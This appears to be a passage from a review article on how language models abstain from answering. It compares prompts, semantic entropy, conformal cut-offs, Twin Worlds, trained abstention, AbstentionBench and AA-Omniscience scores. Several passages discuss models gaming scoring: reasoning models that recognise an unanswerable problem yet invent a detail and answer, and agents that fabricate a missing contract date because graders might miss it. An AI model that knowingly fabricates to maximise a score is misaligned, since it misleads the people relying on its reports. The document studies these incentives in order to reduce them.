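The model becomes more cautious when the payoffs are stated, but it doesn't seem to calculate with them. In a test of extreme values, raising the penalty for errors from 1 to 100 only changed the share of wrong answers from 41.8% to 42.5%. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, the model should never have answered, but it still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

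*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found the same pattern in twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. An operator can therefore make a model more cautious by rewording the prompt, but can't set a precise level of risk by stating a threshold.

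Models may also abstain just because a prompt offers the option. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested this on FLD, a set of formal logic problems. GPT-5.4-nano got 61.9% right when it had to answer, but abstained on 69.4% when the prompt offered "Unknown". In the same two conditions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 78.4% right and abstained on 42.4%. The paper argues that real uncertainty can't explain these figures.

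That conclusion seems too strong, because the answerable problems have only two possible verdicts and a guess is right half the time. If GPT-5.4-nano either knows the answer or guesses, a score of 61.9% means it guesses on about 76% of the problems, which is more than it abstained on. For DeepSeek the estimate is 43%, almost exactly its abstention rate. Still, when the researchers removed the option to abstain and asked again, models got about 66% of the problems they had abstained on right, which is better than chance, so some of the abstention was unnecessary.

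Zong and colleagues also compared their prompt with a simple external gate that withholds the answers for which the model's stated confidence is lowest. They set the cut-off so that both methods answered the same share of PopQA questions.

| Model | Questions answered | Wrong among answers, I-CALM | Wrong among answers, confidence cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 56% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
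| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

Neither method wins on all three models, and both leave about a third of the answers wrong or more.

### Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning

Hintsanen's self-consistency signal is a rough version of semantic entropy, which Cohen and colleagues had compared with IDK-tuning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two sampled answers in the same group if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups:

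semantic entropy = −Σ p(meaning) × ln p(meaning)

Suppose a model gives Keller's birthplace ten times. Seven answers mean Graz, with wordings such as "Graz", "in Graz" and "the Austrian city of Graz" counted together. Two answers mean Vienna and one means Linz. The entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. It would be zero if all ten answers meant Graz and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. A gate withholds the answer when the entropy is above a chosen cut-off. Unlike Hintsanen's formula, this score has no penalty for a missing text, so answers from memory can pass more easily.

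Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model might easily have given a different one. A wrong answer that the model repeats every time has an entropy of zero. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends that hospitals use semantic entropy as a safety gate alongside other safeguards. The others are necessary because the gate would pass a wrong drug dose that the model gives consistently.

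### Conformal abstention, which sets the cut-off on held-out data

A fixed cut-off like 0.55 gives the operator no idea how many of the answers shown will be right. Conformal methods choose the cut-off from held-out questions with known answers, and they come with a mathematical guarantee. In the version by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, the operator chooses the share of questions to answer, written 1 − α. The model answers n held-out questions, and a program sorts the answers from least to most uncertain. The cut-off is the uncertainty score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For a new question,

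1 − α ≤ P(system answers) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

A further guarantee concerns accuracy:

P(right, if the system answers) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

Here c is the number of held-out questions the model got right, and 1 − β is roughly the share of those right answers that fall within the cut-off.

If the model got 60 of 99 held-out questions right and the operator wants to answer half of all questions, the cut-off is the 50th score. If 45 of the 60 right answers fall within it, 1 − β is 45/61, or 0.738. The bound is then 0.738 / 0.51 × 60/99 = 88%, slightly below the 45 out of 50 (90%) observed in the held-out data.

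The guarantee requires that new questions come from the same source as the held-out ones, that the uncertainty scores have no ties, and that the model always give the same answer to the same question. An answer counts as right if the grading program marks it right. The guarantee applies to the average over all questions, so the system could do much worse on one topic.

The proof also has a weak step, because it treats c/n, the accuracy on the held-out questions, as the exact chance of being right on a new one. With 60 right out of 99, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 70%. At 51%, the formula gives 74% instead of 88%. The accuracy bound is therefore an estimate that improves with more held-out data, not a strict guarantee for a small sample.

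Xu and colleagues contrast their approach with a 2024 method by Yadkori and colleagues, which limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. A limit of 10% on that share would allow a system that answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong. The conditional version is more useful to someone reading an answer, although the operator has to try different values of α to reach a desired accuracy.

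A conformal cut-off can't improve an uninformative score. If the score were random, right and wrong answers would be equally likely to pass, and the bound would be close to the model's ordinary accuracy. So Xu and colleagues also built a better score from the model's internal states. For each token, they measure how much the MLP sublayers contribute to the state, how far the state turns from layer to layer, and whether it points in the direction typical of right answers. A small trained model combines these measurements with the token's probability.

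They tested the score on six question sets with three Gemma and Llama models. On average, 75.0% of the answers that passed were right, the highest share of any method compared. For Gemma 3 4B, the score separated right from wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for token probabilities and 0.63 for semantic entropy. On TruthfulQA, semantic entropy reached only 0.44, which is worse than chance, as one would expect if the model consistently repeats popular misconceptions.

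The comparison favours the new score because it was trained on labelled answers from 80% of each dataset. The other scores were originally untrained, and adding a trained calibrator rarely helped because each provides only a single number. Comparing the new score with an ordinary classifier trained on internal states with the same labels would have been fairer.

### Twin Worlds, which changes the names in the text

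Hintsanen's gate checks whether an answer shares words with the supplied text. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, test whether the answer depends on the text or on the model's memory of the people and places in it. Their method has five steps:

1. A program finds the people, organizations, places and dates in the question and the text.
2. It replaces each name with an invented one of the same type throughout, and shifts the dates by up to ten years.
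3. The model answers the altered question, and the program changes any invented names in the answer back to the real ones.
4. The program repeats this with two more sets of names, and a separate language model compares each result with the original answer.
5. The system shows the original answer if at least two of the three results match it, and otherwise abstains.

One question was what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season, but the text mentions only that he spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" in all five ordinary samples, so a gate based on self-consistency would show the answer. With invented names, the model answered "winger" once and found no information twice, so the system abstained.

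The table shows results for GPT-5.1. All the FaithEval questions are unanswerable, and every HotpotQA question comes with the passages needed to answer it. "Sufficient Context" is an alternative gate that checks whether the text contains enough information.

| Method | FaithEval: abstained | HotpotQA: abstained | HotpotQA: right | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 5.1% | 0.1% | 93.2% | 1.6 |
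| Self-consistency | 16.4% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 3.6 |
| Sufficient Context | 70.7% | 14.3% | 78.2% | 17.9 |
| Twin Worlds | 70.1% | 0.3% | 93.9% | 3.8 |

Twin Worlds catches as many unsupported answers as Sufficient Context and withholds far fewer good ones. The small rise in correct answers on HotpotQA can't come from the gate, which can only withhold answers. About 6% of the HotpotQA answers the gate showed were wrong, so it does little to catch errors when the model misreads a text that contains the information it needs.

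Nguyen and colleagues also collected 200 unanswerable questions that both self-consistency and Sufficient Context favoured answering. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of them, self-consistency on 9% and Sufficient Context on 11%. The last two figures are low because of how the researchers chose the questions, so it is fairer to compare Twin Worlds with the four methods not used in the selection, which abstained on 18 to 31%.

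Another of their experiments casts doubt on Hintsanen's paraphrase signal. When they only reworded the names, GPT-5.1 gave a matching answer in 81% of cases with a supporting text and 80% without one. With invented names, the figures were 80% and 22%. Hintsanen rewords the whole question, so the tests differ, but an answer from memory may well stay the same under either kind of rewording.

The method works best when questions involve names, and the researchers exclude mathematics and step-by-step procedures. It may also miss conflicts between sources, because a model that always relies on the first source would give matching answers under every set of names. The method requires four answers per question instead of one, plus three comparisons by the separate model.

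### Gates compared with trained abstention

A model trained to abstain usually answers a fixed share of questions, so for a fair comparison, the gate's cut-off should let the same share of answers through. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* made this comparison with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, using three Qwen and Llama models and three sets of factual questions. It tested gates on the original models and on copies trained only for accuracy, with a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else. One gate used semantic entropy, and another used a probe like GeoDe's.

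The table gives the share of answered questions that were wrong, averaged over the nine combinations. All figures in a row are at the same coverage.

| Trained method | Trained model | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, r = 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
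| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Even on the original model, a gate beats R-Tuning and UCPO. It loses to TruthRL, and the paper explains why by separating two ways to reduce errors:

errors left = original errors − net errors corrected − errors withheld

Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a gate withholds 40 answers, 30 of them wrong. That leaves 10 errors among 60 answers, or 17%. A trained model that abstains on the same questions but also corrects three of the remaining errors leaves 7, or 12%.

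TruthRL gave more right answers than semantic entropy, but it was no better at choosing when to abstain. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions TruthRL abstained on, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy and only 59.5% for plain token probability at the same coverage.

This is the reason for training a model for accuracy first and adding a gate afterwards. Across three settings of TruthRL's abstention reward, accuracy training with a probe as the gate made fewer errors than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower overall. The lead comes from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5 points. On the other two models the methods were nearly tied, with TruthRL ahead by 0.3 points.

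Accuracy training can also damage the signals a gate relies on. It often made token probabilities and semantic entropy less informative for Llama. The probe degraded less because the researchers retrained it on the new model.

A gate's coverage is much easier to adjust than TruthRL's. When the researchers retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, its coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine cases, although Wei and colleagues had found a spread of 18 points on CRAG. Moving a gate's cut-off can produce any coverage. Adding a gate to a model already trained to abstain gives only part of this control, because it can lower the model's coverage but not raise it.

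*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* compared a gate with both an instruction and trained abstention. In its gate, the model first answers and then judges whether its answer is true. Labelled questions convert that judgement into a realistic probability, and the gate shows the answer if the probability is above the threshold. These are averages for the twelve model versions, with scores in points per hundred questions under the penalty rule:

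| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Instruction: answered | Instruction: score | Gate: answered | Gate: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 7% | +5 | 46% | +18 |
| 75% | 3 | 9% | +3 | 17% | +5 |
| 90% | 9 | 8% | −5 | 4% | +1 |

The instruction here is the "I abstain" line, which made the models answer few questions at every threshold. The gate's advantage is clear at 50% but within the margin of error at 75%.

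These results depend on setting the gate with labelled questions of the same kind it will be used on. When the researchers set the gate with TriviaQA and used it on the more obscure facts in PopQA, it did worse at the 75% threshold than abstaining on everything. Conformal methods assume that the two sets of questions match, and can fail this way when they don't. In a separate test on OLMo 3 7B, 100 labelled questions were too few for the gate to gain anything at 75%, but 200 were enough.

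The researchers also trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain according to the threshold in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, which was absent from its training, the trained model scored +0.4 points per hundred questions, while the gate scored +3.6. The trained behaviour was also fragile, since adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions the model answered from 1% to over 93%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored +8.8, so the weak result may be specific to OLMo.

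In at least one setting, a gate performed worse than a plain instruction. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) studied questions that leave out necessary details. In all four models tested, a gate that read internal states scored 0.15 to 0.21 higher than using no gate, but 0.05 to 0.09 lower than a one-line prompt to abstain.

### Access, cost and what the user sees

| Method | Access needed | Extra work for each question | How to adjust caution | A wrong answer the model always repeats |
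|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Prompt | Almost none | Reword the prompt, with unpredictable effects | May prevent it |
| Hintsanen's gate | Text output | 6 to 21 more calls | Move the cut-off | Shown |
| Semantic entropy | Text output | Several more answers, then comparisons | Move the cut-off | Shown |
| Probe | Internal states and labelled answers | A small calculation | Move the cut-off | May catch it |
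| Twin Worlds | Text output and a supplied text | Three more answers and three comparisons | Change how many of the three must match | Often caught if it comes from memory |
| Trained abstention | Weights and usually labelled answers | None | Usually retrain | May prevent it |

A probe takes the least compute to run of these gates, but like the network trained on the Commit-Abstain Circuit, it requires access to the model's internal states. An operator can apply a conformal cut-off to any of the gate scores, and it adds no work once set.

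Most chat systems display text while the model is still writing, but a gate that judges the finished answer has to hold everything back until the checks are complete. Running the extra calls in parallel shortens the wait, but the operator still pays for all of them.

When the gate blocks an answer, it removes any true statements along with the false ones, and the user typically sees a fixed notice instead. A model that abstains by itself can give a more specific response, such as "The contract has no termination date." An operator could get similar detail from a gate by checking each claim separately, as Goren and colleagues do, but this requires more calls.

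## AbstentionBench and the behaviour of released models

Most of the experiments so far altered small open models and measured what changed. Two public benchmarks test models as their developers release them. AbstentionBench concentrates on questions that nobody could answer as they stand. AA-Omniscience uses difficult factual questions that have answers, and it deducts points for wrong responses.

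### Six reasons not to answer

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2025), contains more than 35,000 questions to which a model should not give a definite answer. For example, if a dog owner writes that a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, a model should ask for the dog's weight. The researchers reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17 and built three more. They also included answerable questions to catch models that abstain too often.

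They sorted the unanswerable questions into six scenarios. The examples here are invented.

| Scenario | Why the model should abstain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | Who was the first person to make fire? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Mozart move to New York? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is the world chess champion? |
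| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Is Graz nicer than Vienna? |
| Underspecified context | The problem lacks a necessary detail | Anna bought apples at €2 each. What did she pay? |
| Underspecified intent | The question could mean several things | When did the war end? |

For the three new datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues took mathematics and science questions that open with background and deleted everything before the final question. "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each. How many rolls are there?" would become "How many rolls are there?" Each shortened question is paired with the original, which the model should answer.

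None of AbstentionBench's six scenarios tests questions about ordinary facts that a particular model never learned. The stale questions come closest, because their labels depend on when the model's training data ends. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark and still make up facts such as people's birthdays.

### Counting abstentions

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each reply as an abstention or not, based on the question and the reply. The broad definition of abstention includes caveats, expressions of uncertainty and partial answers, so "probably 1962, though I'm not certain" could count as abstaining even though the reader still gets the guess.

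The judge matched human labels on 88% of a hand-checked sample. Suppose it misclassifies 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers. A model that abstains on 60% of the unanswerable questions would then score 0.88 × 60 + 0.12 × 40 = 57.6%, and one that abstains on 40% would score 42.4%. The 20-point gap shrinks to about 15, so errors of this kind make differences between models look smaller but don't create them. But the sample included only replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and the judge may make different mistakes on models that write in another style.

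The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues also calculated precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found it generally high. This is less reassuring when most of the questions are unanswerable. If 90 of 100 questions are unanswerable, a model that abstains on every question has a precision of 90%. On the datasets that pair each unanswerable question with an intact twin, the same model would have a precision of only 50%.

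### Larger models did not abstain better

GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, but no model led on every dataset. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. The 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 had almost the same average recall.

More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. Models that answered more of the intact arithmetic problems correctly also tended to abstain more on the shortened, incomplete versions, but more accurate models tended to abstain less on questions about events after training.

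The study also compared checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released one after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on written replies and then on preferences generally raised recall, except on problems with missing details, where the first stage lowered it sharply. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered recall again. That drop fits the hallucination tax that Song, Shi and Zhao measured. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the Tülu training data contained few problems with missing details, a shortage that would be easy to fix.

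AbstentionBench tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the scores are out of date as a ranking. The comparisons between two versions of the same model are more useful, because they isolate the effect of a change in training. In a newer result on the benchmark, the Qwen3 models that Arora and colleagues trained with GracefulRL abstained more appropriately when the prompt asked for more caution.

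### Reasoning models that notice the problem and answer anyway

A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before its final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they came from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is supposed to help. When a question lacked a necessary detail, they often made one up and gave a definite answer.

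Both reasoning models learned mainly by imitating worked solutions from stronger models. The experiment therefore shows the effect of copying examples that nearly always end in an answer. The Tülu comparison is more direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

AbstentionBench found that longer reasoning did not improve s1.1's abstention. It cut off the model's reasoning after 512 to 4,096 tokens and forced a final answer. With a higher limit, accuracy rose, but abstention stayed level on the shortened arithmetic problems and fell on another set of unanswerable word problems. Results for o1 were mixed.

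The reasoning contained more doubt than the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to turn this into an explicit abstention. Nguyen and colleagues had found a similar gap in ordinary models.

When Kirichenko and colleagues gave the judge the reasoning as well as the answer, precision fell, especially for s1.1. Its developers had encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticize its own steps, so its reasoning contained doubt about problems it went on to solve. A gate that blocks answers when the reasoning contains doubt would therefore have to check whether the model resolved that doubt before answering.

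A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt improves a model's understanding of uncertainty, but it is an easy way for developers to reduce fabrications.

### AA-Omniscience and its three scores

AA-Omniscience tests the kind of ignorance that AbstentionBench leaves out. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it with 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models have to answer from memory, without a search tool (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025). Many products let the model search, so their users may see fewer errors than the models make on the test.

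Every question has an answer, so an abstention is either a right answer withheld or an error avoided. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, reports three scores:

accuracy = right answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

The net score is the penalty rule with a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator is only the questions a model failed to get right. A rate of 57% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 57% of those questions, not that 57% of all its answers were wrong.

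OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA shows why a single score isn't enough. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but by the definitions above its hallucination rate was 97% and its net score was −56, compared with 25% and −5 for GPT-5-mini.

A model could also have seen the benchmark's published questions in training. Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points, so such exposure doesn't seem to have distorted the ranking.

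### Claude, GPT and Gemini in November 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning setting, has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is accuracy minus the 12% of questions the model gets wrong. The remaining 9% are abstentions and partial answers.

The other shares in the table are upper limits calculated from the published scores. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol must both be below 79%. The limit for Google's two Gemini models comes from the net score. Only Fable 5.2 has a net score above 64, and a model that makes almost no errors has a net score close to its accuracy, so neither Gemini model can have got more than about 66% right.

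| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | Below 79% | At least 12% | At least 8% | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | Below 79% | At least 11% | At least 9% | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | At most 66% | Under 5% | At least 32% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | At most 66% | Under 5% | At least 32% | 4% |

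Fable 5.2 attempts about nine questions in ten and is right on 87% of those it answers in full, whereas the Gemini models leave a third or more of the questions without a full answer and hardly ever get one wrong.

Which policy is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. A Gemini model with a 4% hallucination rate would beat that if it got about half the questions right. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score −29, and abstaining on every question would be better. Someone checking a drug interaction should perhaps use a different model, or at least different settings, from someone looking up trivia.

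The 4% rate also doesn't measure whether the Gemini models abstain on the right questions, because a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, which is third on the same list at 8%, is small enough to run on a phone, so its low rate is very unlikely to come from knowing the answers.

Fable 5.2's results at different reasoning settings bear on whether reasoning harms abstention. It got 77% right and 13% wrong at the high setting, and 79% right and 12% wrong at the maximum setting. Its hallucination rate stayed at about 57%. More reasoning therefore made this model slightly more accurate and no more likely to guess, unlike s1.1 on unanswerable word problems. The comparison covers only one model and questions that have answers, and the one-point fall in errors may be due to rounding.

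### Knowing more or guessing less

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored barely above zero, so they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. A net score of 67 a year later is a large improvement, which a model can achieve either by learning more facts or by abstaining on more of those it doesn't know.

The recent Claude models mostly did the first. Artificial Analysis (2026) published enough figures on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to calculate the shares.

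| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Original | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% |
| Fable 5.1, maximum | Original | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% |
| Fable 5.2, maximum | Version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, so the net score stayed the same. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Fable 5.1 would have scored 3.6 points lower than Fable 5. Fable 5.2 gave half as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1 without abstaining more often.

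Part of Fable 5.2's gain may come from the new questions. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected ambiguous and faulty questions, which could have raised scores. But it also removed questions that had become too easy, and most models scored lower on the new set as a result, so much of the gain is probably real.

Claude Opus 5 changed in a similar way to Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

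Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. If Sol had got 50% of the questions right, it would have got 46% wrong and left 4% without a full answer, while Astra would have got 54% right and 23% wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% comes from the newer question set, so it can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's 51%.

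These changes don't form a steady trend toward abstention. Within a few months, one developer's models began to guess more and another's began to guess much less. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes a strong relationship between accuracy and size among open models, whereas AbstentionBench found almost no relationship between size and abstention. Scaling up seems to teach a model more facts without teaching it when to abstain.

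### What the leaderboard rewards

Kalai and colleagues argued that fabrication will persist as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. The Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, now partly addresses this problem. In the October 2026 version, AA-Omniscience accounts for 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for "non-hallucination".

The combination has odd effects, though. Assume that non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, and consider small changes to Fable 5.2's results.

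| Right / wrong / other | Change | Net score | Points toward the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 / 12 / 9 | None | 67 | 7.9 + 2.14 = 10.04 |
| 79 / 11 / 10 | One error becomes an abstention | 68 | 7.9 + 2.38 = 10.28 |
| 80 / 11 / 9 | One error becomes a right answer | 69 | 8.0 + 2.25 = 10.25 |
| 80 / 12 / 8 | One abstention becomes a right answer | 68 | 8.0 + 2.00 = 10.00 |

Replacing an error with an abstention can raise the total slightly more than replacing it with the right answer, and answering correctly instead of abstaining can lower the total. This happens because the hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so each additional right answer shrinks the denominator and makes the remaining errors count for more. The effect is strongest for models that already know most of the answers. For a model with 40% right answers, 30% errors and 30%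 abstentions, turning an abstention into a right answer still raises the total, from 6.50 to 6.56.

The net score has none of these problems and ranks the four cases sensibly.

### Why a score doesn't identify the method

A benchmark scores only the finished reply, so it cannot show whether a low hallucination rate comes from fine-tuning on admissions of ignorance, a reward for abstaining, a hidden instruction or a gate. Research from inside the companies gives hints. Kalai's group at OpenAI recommends penalties for wrong answers, and Anthropic's researchers traced a default-refusal circuit in an earlier Claude model. Both publications predate GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2, so neither explains how those models achieved their rates.

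Error rates that developers report for their own models need to be interpreted as carefully as benchmark error rates. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Terra reduced factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7% on OpenAI's internal tests. If those are shares of all questions, the model could have achieved this by learning the answers to about 37% of them, by abstaining on the same 37%, or by some mixture of the two. The error rate would be the same in each case, although users would notice the difference.

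A score can describe more than one model. When a safety filter flags a message to Fable 5, the system can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded this in about 8% of tasks across its index, mostly on scientific questions. The fallback exists to prevent harm, not to handle missing knowledge, but it affects which model's knowledge and caution the test measures. Artificial Analysis labels the Fable 5.2 results "default fallback", so they also describe the product users get rather than a single model.

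The answer format can also affect abstention rates, since the earlier tests on logic problems showed that offering an "Unknown" option can itself produce some abstentions. An open question has no such option, so a model must produce "I don't know" unprompted or on instruction. Abstention rates from the two formats therefore shouldn't be ranked together. Artificial Analysis now also runs a multiple-choice version of a hard general exam with an option to decline. Another of its tests checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded. Combining the two ideas would show how much of a model's abstention persists when the format changes.

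### Fabrication in longer tasks

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps and produce reports and spreadsheets in which one invented figure is hard to spot. Short factual questions don't test whether an agent that lacks a document it needs will invent the contents, leave a gap without mentioning it, or stop and say what is missing.

One legal benchmark now gives no credit to a document that contains a material fabrication, even if the document meets every requirement. This rule applies in the version that Artificial Analysis built with the legal software company Harvey, in which agents work on 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law and graders compare each finished document with the task's sources.

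Whether this encourages an agent to admit a gap depends on how the graders score the admission. Suppose a contract summary must include a termination date that the agent can't find. If omitting the date loses all credit, an honest gap and a detected fabrication both score zero, so inventing a date has a higher expected score whenever the graders might miss the fabrication. For honesty to be the better choice, the rubric would have to give some credit for "the contract has no termination date", just as an exam has to score "I don't know" above a wrong answer.
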